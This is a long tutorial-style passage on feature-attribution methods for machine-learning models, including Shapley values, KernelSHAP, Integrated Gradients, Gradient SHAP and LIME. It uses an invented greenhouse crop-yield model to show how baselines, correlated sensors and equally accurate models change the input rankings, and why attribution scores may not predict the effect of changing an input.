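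Researchers disagree about which of the two methods is better. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a form of regression that penalises large coefficients was much more accurate than averaging over sampled orders, both for a decision tree with ten inputs and for one that used only 3 of its 100 inputs. Mayer and Wüthrich lean towards permutation sampling with reversed orders, because it recovers the additive parts of a model and the equivalent regression does not. In the invented model, for instance, humidity adds exactly 0.2 in every order, so its score is the same whichever orders are sampled.

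### Newer estimators

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 aims to improve accuracy with the same number of model runs. One approach changes which subsets of inputs the analyst draws. The original KernelSHAP draws very small and very large subsets most often. With 20 inputs, it draws subsets of size one about five times as often as subsets of size ten. Leverage SHAP, as *RelShap* (2026) describes it, fits the same regression but chooses subsets by their leverage, a measure of how strongly each one can influence the fit. This amounts to drawing every size equally often.

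In theory, the advantage of this change depends on the version of the method. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) derives how many runs are enough for the error to settle into a predictable pattern. With n inputs, that number grows as n(log n)⁴ for KernelSHAP and n(log n)² for Leverage SHAP. *Adalina* (2026) analyses a variant of KernelSHAP that is right on average at any sample size, and finds that the number of runs needed grows as n log n for both ways of drawing subsets. At that rate, going from 20 inputs to 40 multiplies the runs needed by about 2.5, while the number of possible subsets grows about a million times.

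Another approach, described in *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026), adds coefficients for interactions between inputs to the regression, then divides each one equally among the inputs involved. The paper also explains why it helps to draw each subset together with its complement, the subset of all the inputs it leaves out. Given enough samples, ordinary KernelSHAP sampled this way produces exactly the same estimates as a regression with a coefficient for every pair of inputs, so the analyst doesn't have to fit the larger regression to get them.

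Fumagalli and colleagues tested their method on 15 prediction tasks with 8 to 101 inputs, using up to 20,000 runs for each explanation. Adding interactions among three inputs gave the best estimates on five of the tasks, all of which had 30 inputs or fewer. With 60 or more inputs, the improvement was modest because the regression could include only a few of the possible interactions. A yield model with 20 inputs would need 1,350 coefficients to cover every input, pair and group of three, and so at least that many runs.

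Only one competing method, from *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), did about as well. Among simpler methods, averaging over orders uses each model run for only one or two scores. Reusing every run for every score requires fewer runs, but the error then depends on the size of the model's outputs, which can be large. The paper's method trains a second model to imitate the outputs, computes Shapley values for the imitation, and corrects them using the remaining differences between the two models' outputs. The error then depends only on how well the imitation fits.

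Fumagalli and colleagues point out that this competitor had an advantage in their tests, because it imitates the model with decision trees and all the models for tabular data were built from decision trees. It may do less well on a neural yield network. None of these comparisons includes a crop model.

*Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on leverage sampling and on work that the game theorist Guillermo Owen published in 1972. Owen's version of the Shapley value averages over probabilities instead of orders or weighted subsets. To find light's share, the analyst picks a probability q, switches each other input to its recommended value with that probability, and measures how much light adds on average. In the invented model, light adds 6, plus 3 more if CO2 has changed, so the average is 6 + 3q. Averaging this over all values of q from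 0 to 1 gives light's Shapley value, 7.5.

### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

All the methods so far need only the model's outputs. With a neural network, an analyst can also calculate the gradient, which is the list of slopes at one point, one for each input. Each slope measures how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly. Software computes all the slopes in a single backward pass through the network, whether it has five inputs or 5,000.

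At the recommendation, the slope is 9 for light, 7 for CO2, 0 for temperature, 0.2 for humidity and 0.1 for nutrient strength. A search for the highest yield stops where further changes no longer help, so any input it sets inside the permitted range, rather than at a limit, has a slope of zero. Temperature's slope is therefore zero even though temperature added 0.8 to this recommendation, which makes plain gradients a poor way to explain the result of a search.

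Sundararajan and colleagues object to gradients on similar grounds, using a function that rises until its input reaches 1 and then stays flat. If the input goes from 0 to 2, the output increases, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the gradient gives no credit to the only input that changed. The same would happen with a crop that already gets all the light it can use.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, uses the slopes along the whole way from the baseline to the input. The score for input i is

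IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where x′ is the baseline, x is the input to be explained, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope along a straight line between them, and the score multiplies it by the distance the input has moved.

In the invented model, light and CO2 both equal α along this line, and temperature equals 0.4α. The slope for light is 6 + 3α, which averages 7.5, and the slope for CO2 is 4 + 3α, which averages 5.5. The slope for temperature falls steadily from 4 to 0, so it averages 2, and multiplying by the distance of 0.4 gives 0.8. Humidity and nutrient strength again score 0.2 and 0.1. All five scores equal the Shapley values, and the calculation for light is the same as Owen's with α in place of q.

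Software approximates the average with a limited number of points. With one point, at the recommendation itself, the scores add up to 16.3. With 20 evenly spaced points ending at the recommendation, they add up to 14.21, and with 300 the error is below 0.01. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to bring the sum within 5% of the true total. Because that total is known, they advise analysts to compare it with the sum of the scores and add points if the two differ.

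Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree whenever a model consists of separate curves for single inputs and plain products of different inputs, as the invented model does. They can differ when an interaction is curved. If the term 3LC were 3L²C, the two inputs would help each other little until the light was quite strong. The yield would stay the same at all 32 combinations of current and recommended settings, because L is always 0 or 1 in them and squaring changes neither value. The Shapley values would therefore stay at 7.5 for light and 5.5 for CO2. Integrated Gradients would give light 8 and CO2 5, because it also uses the slopes between those combinations, which would change.

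Sundararajan and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the output equals the smaller of two inputs. A plant might respond this way if its growth depended on whichever of two resources was scarcer. If both inputs start at 0 and one rises to 1 while the other rises to 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input that reaches only 1, because it is the smaller one throughout. The Shapley value splits the credit equally, because neither input adds anything until the other has changed. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

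The two methods also run the model on different inputs. Shapley values use mixtures, such as recommended light with current CO2, while Integrated Gradients uses points where every input has moved the same fraction of the way from its current value to its recommended one. Either kind of input may be unlike anything in the training records, but the mixtures are directly relevant to a grower who might adopt only some of the recommended changes.

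Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to claims that integrated gradients is the unique method meeting certain conditions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) has since given four sets of conditions, each of which singles out the method within a class of methods. As with Shapley values, these results are not a good reason to use the method unless one wants those conditions.

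### Gradient SHAP for recurrent networks

Many networks that work with sensor records are recurrent, meaning they read a sequence one time step at a time and carry forward a summary of the earlier steps. Each reading at each time step is an input. For a day with 5,760 readings, permutation sampling would need 5,761 runs of the network for a single order, whereas one backward pass gives all the slopes.

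Gradient SHAP scores each input using a set of baselines, such as past days from the greenhouse records. It draws a baseline at random, picks a random point on the line between the baseline and the actual input values, and calculates the slope of the network's output with respect to each input at that point. It then multiplies each slope by the difference between that input's actual and baseline values. An input's score is the average of these products over many draws. In symbols, the score for input i is the average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ over random baselines x′ and random values of α, where α is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the actual values at which the slope is calculated.

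With the current settings as the only baseline, each draw in the invented model gives light a score of 6 + 3α. The scores range from 6 to 9 with a standard deviation of 0.87, so averaging 100 draws gives a typical error of 0.09. The total has a typical error of 0.13. A recurrent network may need more draws. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 points for Integrated Gradients on a recurrent translation network because its output was highly nonlinear.

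The scores can be added up over time. If each of the 288 CO2 readings in a day has its own score, the sum of those scores is a score for CO2 over the whole day, and separate sums for the morning and afternoon show when CO2 mattered.

Gradient SHAP in effect averages Integrated Gradients over several baselines. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a way to estimate Shapley values, but this is true only where Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree. For the version of the model with 3L²C, more draws would bring the scores closer to the Integrated Gradients scores of 8 and 5, not the Shapley values of 7.5 and 5.5.

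Deep SHAP, another method from Lundberg and Lee, is faster because it passes contributions backwards through the network using a fixed rule for each component. Sarpong and Commey say it is exact only for simple networks with a single baseline. Many recurrent networks are not in that group because they multiply one internal signal by another to control what they store.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) replaces the network with a simple model that is accurate only near the set of inputs that produced the recommendation. The analyst samples many sets of inputs near the original, runs the network on each, and fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to the closer sets. Each input's coefficient is its score. As Lundberg and Lee describe it, LIME also penalises complicated formulas, which can remove weak inputs such as humidity.

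The result depends on what counts as near. Suppose that the analyst draws settings evenly within a distance w of the recommendation for each input, never goes outside the permitted range, weights all the samples equally, and takes enough of them to make sampling error negligible. For the invented model, LIME then gives these slopes:

| Sampling width w | Light | CO2 | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
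| 0.1 | 8.85 | 6.85 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8.25 | 6.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 2 |
| 2 (the whole range) | 6 | 4 | 4 |

With a narrow width, the slopes are close to the gradient, and temperature seems not to matter. As the width grows, the samples include more settings with low CO2, where extra light helps less, so the slope for light falls. The samples also include more settings that are too cold, so the slope for temperature rises. At full width, the explanation is no longer local, and its slopes equal the averages from Morris screening.

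The right width depends on what the grower wants to know, so it can't be chosen by quality of fit alone. The linear formula reproduces more than 99% of the variation at a width of 0.1 but only 88% over the whole range, so choosing the best fit would always mean choosing a narrow width. A narrow width is right for a grower who wants to know about small adjustments to the recommended settings. It gives little information about the change from the current settings, which are a full unit away for light and CO2.

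LIME can also use simplified inputs that are either on or off, here set to their recommended or baseline values, and KernelSHAP is LIME with a particular choice of weights. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes both as linear fits that differ in how they vary the inputs and weight the errors. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for choosing its weights by rule of thumb, since most choices do not produce scores with the correct total. For example, if each input at its baseline value halved the weight of a combination, the scores would be 8 for light and 6 for CO2, and the total would be 15.1.

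### What each method needs and costs

The choice of method often depends on the analyst's access to the model. If a supplier provides only a page where users enter settings and read the predicted yield, gradients are unavailable. Gradients are also of little use for models built from decision trees, because the outputs of these models change in steps. The amounts of computation below are for explaining one prediction by a model with 20 inputs, using a single baseline if the method needs one.

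| Method | Access needed | Cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time | Outputs | 21 runs | Omits interactions or counts them more than once |
| Exact Shapley values | Outputs | 1,048,576 runs | Cost doubles with each input |
| Permutation sampling | Outputs | 21 runs per order, or 40 with its reverse | Sampling error |
| KernelSHAP | Outputs | At least 21 runs, usually many more | Sampling error |
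| Gradient | Slopes | One gradient | Zero wherever the output is flat |
| Integrated Gradients | Slopes | Usually 20 to 300 gradients | Error if the points are too few |
| Gradient SHAP | Slopes | One gradient per draw | Sampling error |
| LIME | Outputs | One run per sample | Depends on the sampling width |

Computing a gradient takes somewhat longer than an ordinary run, but both are quick for a small network. With 20 inputs and one baseline, an analyst can calculate exact Shapley values and has little reason to accept sampling error. If a recommendation changes only six or seven settings, the exact calculation takes at most 128 runs, because inputs that stay at their baseline values score zero and can be left out. Sampling becomes necessary when the baseline is a large set of records or the model has many more inputs. For a recurrent network with thousands of readings, gradient methods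 are the practical choice if the analyst can get the gradients.

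## Why do methods, baselines and equally accurate models give different rankings?

Two analysts can explain the same recommendation without making mistakes and still give the grower different rankings of the inputs. They may have used different baselines, treated related sensors differently, or explained two networks that predict yield equally well. In the invented model, each difference is enough to change which input ranks first.

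### Changing the baseline

In the invented recommendation, temperature scored only 0.8. If a second grower starts from the coldest permitted setpoint, −1, and the same network recommends the same settings, temperature scores 9.8. Light still scores 7.5 and CO2 5.5, so temperature moves from third place to first.

One input's baseline can also affect another input's score. If a third grower has CO2 dosing at −1 and everything else at 0, light adds 3 units when it changes before CO2 and 9 when it changes after. Light's Shapley value drops from 7.5 to 6, even though this grower would change the lamps by the same amount as the first. CO2's value rises to 11, so it ranks first.

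Bilodeau and colleagues point out that scores that add up to the whole gain also depend on how the network behaves far from the recommendation. Suppose the training records include few cold days, and the network's predictions at a setpoint of −1 are 5 units too low. The second grower's temperature score would then be 14.8 instead of 9.8, even if the network were perfectly accurate near the recommended settings.

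*FRInGe* (2026) describes several attempts to make the baseline less arbitrary, including averaging over many baselines, as Gradient SHAP does. In the invented model, averaging over the whole permitted range gives temperature a score of about 2.5. This score depends less on any single baseline, but it is wrong for both growers, since the temperature change would gain the first 0.8 and the second 9.8. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) argues that the application should determine the baseline, and that zero or the average is not always a good choice. In the greenhouse example, the appropriate baseline is the grower's current settings.

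### Two sensors for the same light

Greenhouses often have several instruments that measure nearly the same thing. Suppose the invented greenhouse has a second light sensor, S, whose reading always equals L. A network could then learn 3L + 3S instead of 6L. Its predictions for the recorded data would not change, but light's score of 7.5 would split into 4.5 for L and 3.0 for S, so CO2 would rank first with 5.5.

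If more inputs duplicated the light reading, light could rank even lower. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) warns that correlated inputs can all miss the top ten even though their combined score would put them in it.

Grouping works here as it does for irrigation and drainage. *groupShapley* (2021) calculates Shapley values for groups, so the analyst switches L and S together. The pair then gets 7.5, light's original value, and returns to first place.

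Adding up the separate scores afterwards gives the same answer here, but it doesn't always. Suppose the network calculated the interaction from the lower of the two light readings, as 3 × min(L, S) × C. Its predictions for the recorded data would be the same, because the two readings are always equal there. But the 3 extra units would now appear only once L, S and C had all changed, so each would receive 1. L and S would then score 4 each, for a total of 8, and CO2 would score 5. Switching L and S together still gives 7.5 for light and 5.5 for CO2, so it is safer to group the inputs before calculating the scores.

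The analyst also has to choose the groups. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) suggests using either subject knowledge or correlations in the data. Correlations alone could be a poor guide in a greenhouse. If a grower has always turned up the lamps and the CO2 together, grouping by correlation would combine them, even though the grower can set them separately and may want to know about each.

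### Filling in the absent inputs

When the baseline is a set of past records, the analyst has to decide how to fill in the inputs that do not yet have their actual values. Marginal Shapley values fill them in from records drawn at random, whatever the known inputs are. Conditional Shapley values fill them in with values that are likely given the known inputs. If K is the set of known inputs, X is a random record and x is the input to be explained, the two versions use

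marginal: v(K) = average of f(x_K, X_rest)

conditional: v(K) = average of f(X), given that X_K = x_K

where "rest" means the inputs outside K. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent of one another.

A duplicated sensor shows how much the rankings can differ. Suppose that light (L) and CO2 average 0 in the records and vary independently, and that the duplicate light sensor's reading (S) always equals L. One network uses only L, and another has learned 3L + 3S.

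| Network | Version | Light sensor L | Light sensor S | CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only L | Marginal | 7.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Reads only L | Conditional | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Uses 3L + 3S | Marginal | 4.5 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Uses 3L + 3S | Conditional | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.0 |

In the conditional version, S gets as much credit as L even when the network never reads it. Once S is known, L is known too, so whichever sensor comes first in an order gets all 6 units that light adds by itself, and the other gets none. Each sensor averages 3 units. The interaction adds 3 units once CO2 and at least one light sensor are known. CO2 completes that combination in four of the six orders and each sensor in one, so CO2 gets 2 of these units and the sensors get 0.5 each.

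Researchers disagree about which version is right. SHAP was originally justified with conditional averages, and its software used marginal averages only as an approximation. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that the marginal version is the correct one and that later attempts to improve on it were flawed. The main objection to the conditional version, given in the table, is that an input can get credit without affecting the network's output.

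The main objection to the marginal version is that it evaluates the network on impossible inputs, here L = 1 with S = 0. A network that had learned 10L − 4S would fit the records just as well, but its marginal scores would be 11.5 for L and −4 for S. A grower could easily take the negative score to mean that one of the light sensors was reporting something bad for the crop.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. They recommend marginal values for explaining a particular model and conditional values for studying relationships in the data. They tested both on loan data and gene data.

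For the loans, they trained a linear model to predict default, set each applicant's highest-ranked inputs to their averages one by one, and recorded the predicted risk. The risk fell much more when they used the marginal ranking. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a linear model the marginal score is exactly the effect of setting an input to its average.

For the genes, Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a model that tends to select only a few genes from each correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 because it also credited genes that the model had left out. They add that the model itself can be fitted to spread credit among correlated genes.

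A grower who wants to know what raised the predicted yield is asking about the network, so marginal values are the better choice, provided the analyst first groups physically linked inputs. Grouping L and S removes the conflict in this example, because marginal and conditional values are then both 7.5 for light and 5.5 for CO2 in either network. Conditional values are more useful for checking whether an input left out of the model still influences it through a substitute.

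Many analysts may never make this choice deliberately. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used SHAP software default to the marginal version. Ease of understanding is not a good basis for the choice either. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the variant that analysts rated clearest fills in every absent input separately, which creates even more impossible combinations.

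### Networks that are equally accurate

Networks that had learned 6L, 3L + 3S or 10L − 4S would make the same predictions for every record, so their accuracy can't be used to choose between them. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Exact duplicates are an extreme case, but models can also be about equally accurate while relying on different inputs that carry overlapping information.

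Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose reporting a range of importance instead of one figure. They choose a reference model and a class of models, then consider every model in the class whose expected error is at most ε above the reference model's. They call this collection the Rashomon set. For each model in it, they measure how much the model relies on an input:

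reliance = error with the input shuffled ÷ error with the input intact

A reliance of 1 means that shuffling the input doesn't change the model's error, and a reliance of 2 means that shuffling doubles it. The importance range runs from the lowest reliance in the set to the highest.

Suppose that random variation in the harvests gives the invented model a mean squared error of 2. If a network reads the light level only from L, shuffling L raises the error from 2 to 28, so its reliance on L is 28 ÷ 2 = 14. A network that reads the light level only from S is just as accurate, but its reliance on L is 1. Reliance on L among equally accurate networks therefore ranges from 1 to at least 14. If the analyst shuffles L and S together, the reliance is 14 for both networks. Accurate prediction depends heavily on knowing the light level, which either sensor can supply.

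Fisher and colleagues applied the idea to COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They couldn't inspect the proprietary model, so they studied a broad class of models that predicted its scores fairly accurately. They concluded that race, sex and possible substitutes for them were probably not the dominant factors. This inference assumes that at least one accurate model in their class relies on those inputs as much as COMPAS does. A grower whose supplier keeps its network secret could use the same approach under the same assumption.

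Fisher and colleagues described calculating the full range for neural networks as an open problem. An analyst can instead retrain the yield network several times from different random starting weights and report the lowest and highest scores. This probably understates the range, because every run uses the same design and training procedure. Two models with equal overall accuracy can also make different predictions for a particular greenhouse. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes this from cases where models make the same prediction but rely on different inputs. To explain one recommendation, the analyst should compare scores only among networks that predict roughly the same gain from it.

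Averaging the scores of all the networks into a single ranking can hide their disagreements. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes an alternative that keeps only the comparisons on which every sufficiently accurate model agrees. The three invented networks all rank CO2 above temperature but disagree about whether L ranks above CO2, so this method would keep the first comparison and omit the second. An incomplete ranking like this is more useful to a grower than a complete one that could change when the supplier retrains the network.

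### How often do methods disagree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Most of them judged disagreement by which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. They rarely compared the scores themselves, because different methods measure different quantities.

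The researchers then compared six methods on tabular data, text and images. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, scored single pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001. These results vary too much for a single figure to describe how often methods disagree.

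Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, Integrated Gradients consistently agreed with a method that multiplies each slope by the input's value, and both disagreed with plain gradients. In the invented model, plain gradients at the recommendation rank temperature last, while Shapley values rank it third. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.7, and it falls to 0 with a temperature baseline of −1, although both calculations are exact.

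In a follow-up survey, Krishna and colleagues showed participants conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. In the example above, the analyst can easily resolve the conflict after learning which change the grower is asking about.

### Randomising the weights

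Some methods may produce plausible scores that have little to do with the trained network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones and recalculating the scores. If the scores hardly change, they can't describe what the network learned. The researchers also compared the scores for a network trained on randomly shuffled labels with those for a network trained on the correct labels.

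On image networks, plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative slopes as it works backwards through the network, hardly changed when the weights were random. Integrated Gradients produced images that still looked similar, and its ranking by absolute score stayed fairly stable, but the signs were scrambled.

Adebayo and colleagues attribute the similarity to the input, which can dominate the result when a method multiplies it by the slopes. The same could happen in a greenhouse. The invented recommendation moves light and CO2 by a full unit and temperature by only 0.4, so even a network with random weights would tend to give light and CO2 larger scores than temperature. An analyst who runs this test on a yield network should therefore compare the signs and sizes of the scores as well as their order.

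Later work made the test less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data and the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the results also depend on how the weights are randomised. Failing the test is still a useful warning, but passing it shows only that the scores depend on the weights, not that they are correct.

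### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have found that rankings can change even when the method stays the same. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP with different samples of 100 background records. In one example, two runs for the same loan refusal by the same network shared none of their top three inputs. Such changes occurred even when confidence in the prediction was high.

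Hwang and colleagues also retrained the models and compared the resulting variation with that from rerunning SHAP. Retraining generally caused more variation on small datasets, and rerunning SHAP caused more on large ones. Their two small datasets had 392 and 988 records, several times the number of harvests a greenhouse has in a year, so retraining may be the greater problem for a yield network. Using a single baseline and exact Shapley values eliminates the variation from sampling.

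Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, report that retraining made rankings unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also prove that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can simultaneously be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete. This is because if equally good models rank two inputs in opposite orders, no single ranking can match them all.

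Their remedy is to average SHAP scores over at least 25 models and report a tie when it's unclear which of two inputs ranks higher. The average describes the collection of models, but the grower's recommendation may have come from only one of them. Averaging the scores would suit a system that bases its recommendations on the average prediction of all the models.

Methods also disagree with one another. In the credit-risk study *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs. But the input LIME ranked first was eleventh under SHAP, and the rankings of the eight shared inputs were not significantly correlated. A short list of important inputs may therefore be more reliable than their order.

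Even rounding an input can change its attribution score. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested replacing exact ages with age bands while leaving the model unchanged. With SHAP, the score for age changed by more than the normal variation between runs in all six conditions. With LIME, this happened in only two, partly because LIME's scores varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs, which makes real changes harder to detect. A greenhouse system that stores temperature in whole degrees could have the same problem.

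### What agreement between methods shows

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether it should be reassuring when several methods give the same ranking. They trained a small neural classifier to detect positive and negative sentiment from 116 internal features of the language model GPT-2 Small. They then scored the features with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method. The correlations between the methods' rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.80.

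The researchers also changed each feature inside the language model and measured the effect on its output. The correlation between the sizes of the scores and these effects was at most 0.28, and the scores did not reliably predict the direction of the effects. Part of this mismatch may arise because the methods explained the classifier's output, while the researchers measured the language model's. Still, the methods agreed with each other, so comparing them would not have revealed the mismatch.

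Methods that share a model, data and a baseline can also share an error. When the network's predictions at the coldest setpoint are 5 units too low, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give temperature a score of 14.8 instead of the correct 9.8. A third method with the same baseline would not reveal the mistake. The capsicum study's comparison of two methods has the same limitation. Retraining the network might not help either, because the records would still contain few cold days. To find the error, the analyst would need harvest records from a greenhouse that had run at the coldest setpoint.

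## Does a high score mean that changing the input would change the prediction?

Attribution scores can mislead a grower even when the network is accurate and the methods agree. Suppose a grower using the invented five-input model runs the greenhouse warm, at a temperature setpoint of 0.9, and the software uses the coldest permitted setpoint, −1, as its baseline. The temperature term, −5(T − 0.4)², is −9.8 at the baseline and −1.25 at 0.9, so temperature gets a score of +8.55. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give this score because temperature doesn't interact with any other input.

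Raising the setpoint from 0.9 would lower the predicted yield despite the high score, because the slope there is −5. Raising it to 1 would reduce the prediction by 0.55 units, and lowering it to 0.4 would add 1.25. A grower could easily misread the score as a reason to turn up the heating. The score correctly measures how much better 0.9 is than −1, but the grower needs to know what the model would predict if the setpoint moved from its current value, which researchers call the model's counterfactual behaviour. Sarpong and Commey describe confusion between the two as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

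A less extreme baseline doesn't solve the problem. If the baseline is the average over the whole permitted range, temperature still scores about +1.2 at 0.9. The score is positive wherever the setpoint is better than average, which is above about −0.3, but more heat raises the prediction only below 0.4. The score therefore has the wrong sign for predicting the effect of more heat across 65% of the scale. It is positive above 0.4, where more heat lowers the prediction, and negative below −0.3, where more heat raises it.

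The comparison data can also change the sign of a score when the model and the input stay the same. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) considers people who change their own data to get a better prediction, and uses the model x₁ − x₂² as an example. For someone with x₂ = 4, the slope with respect to x₂ is −8, and raising x₂ lowers the prediction. The Shapley value of x₂ is −3 if other people's values of x₂ are spread evenly between 2 and 5, but +12 if they are spread evenly between 2 and 8.

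### Different models with the same scores

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a broad class of methods can fail in this way. Their theorem covers methods that are complete (the scores add up to the total gain over the baseline) and linear (the scores for a sum of models are the sums of the models' separate scores). These two properties are the efficiency and linearity conditions for Shapley values, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both.

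The theorem also assumes that the models are flexible enough that their behaviour near one setting does not determine their behaviour further away, which is easily true of neural networks. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about, as −1 is well outside the neighbourhood of 0.9.

The proof is easier to follow with two more versions of the invented model that differ only in the temperature term.

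| Temperature term | Score at T = 0.9, baseline −1 | Effect of raising T to 1 | Effect of lowering T to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5(T − 0.4)² | +8.55 | −0.55 | +1.25 |
| 4.5T | +8.55 | +0.45 | −2.25 |
| Rises by 8.55 between −1 and 0, then stays flat | +8.55 | 0 | 0 |

The scores for the other four inputs are also the same in all three models, because temperature has a term to itself. An analyst who sees only the scores must therefore give the same answer for every model when the grower asks whether more heat would raise the prediction. In fact, more heat would raise it only in the straight-line model.

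The same method works for flexible models in general. We can keep a model's behaviour near the current setting fixed and change its outputs further away until the score reaches any chosen value. A score of +8.55 is therefore compatible with any behaviour near 0.9.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of sensitivity, the chance that the analyst answers yes when more heat would raise the prediction, and specificity, the chance that the analyst answers no when it wouldn't. An analyst who ignores the scores and says yes at random 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 70%, for a total of 100%. According to the theorem, no way of reading complete and linear scores can guarantee a higher total across all possible models. The theorem applies to practical questions such as whether a model relies on an input it should ignore and which change would improve an outcome.

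This is a worst-case result, and the worst case might be rare. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also analyse a family of functions of a single variable. Even with no other inputs involved, they find that the score's sign gives the wrong direction with a probability between about 0.286 and 0.5.

Conditional Shapley values can give credit to an input that the network never uses. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that the sign of this credit can flip between datasets. Suppose a network uses CO2 but ignores the reading from a lamp meter. A high lamp reading gets a positive score if the growers in the records dosed more CO2 when the lamps were on, and a negative score if they dosed less. In both cases, changing the lamp reading would have no effect on the prediction.

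### Does this happen in trained networks?

The theorem shows that for some possible networks, no way of interpreting the scores can reliably establish whether changing an input would change the prediction. A supplier's network might not be one of them, since training on real harvest data may produce smoother curves than those in a mathematical counterexample.

Bilodeau and colleagues looked for the problem in ordinary networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, some tabular and some image. For 20 test examples, they moved inputs by up to 10% of their range, which would be at most 0.2 on the invented temperature scale. They then checked whether attribution scores from SHAP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could predict the model's response.

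SHAP and Integrated Gradients often performed close to random guessing. The theorem doesn't cover the other three methods, because their scores don't generally add up to the required total. The paper plots sensitivity against specificity but gives no table of overall scores, so it is better evidence that the problem occurs in practice than of how much one method beats another. None of the networks predicted crop yield.

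Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiment inside a language model is consistent with this, since scores did not reliably predict the direction of effects. Their evidence is weaker because they tested too few features to rule out a modest relationship between scores and effects.

### Linear models and small changes

Scores are a safe guide to changes if the model is linear and the analyst knows the baseline. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the formula for an input's SHAP score in a linear model with independent inputs:

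score = coefficient × (actual value − average value)

Even in a linear model, the sign of a score can mislead. If light had a coefficient of 6 and an average of 0, a grower with light at −0.5 would see a score of −3, although more light would raise the prediction. Dividing the score by the input's difference from its average gives the coefficient, which is how much the prediction changes per unit of that input, whatever the input's current value.

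For a curve, the same division gives only the average slope between the baseline and the input. Temperature's score of 8.55 divided by its distance from the baseline, 1.9, gives an average slope of 4.5 between −1 and 0.9, but the slope at 0.9 is negative.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient gives the right answer for very small changes, whatever the model's overall shape, as long as the model is smooth at that point and the slope isn't zero. How small the change must be depends on how quickly the slope changes. In the invented model, temperature's slope changes by 10 for every unit of T, so a forecast based on the slope alone is off by 5s² after a step of size s.

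| Change from T = 0.9 | Forecast from the slope | Actual change in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Lower by 0.1 | +0.50 | +0.45 |
| Lower by 0.5 | +2.50 | +1.25 |
| Lower by 1.0 | +5.00 | 0 |

The forecast gives the right direction for any reduction of less than a full unit, but it increasingly overstates the gain as the reduction grows. A grower who kept cooling the greenhouse because of the slope would go well below the best temperature.

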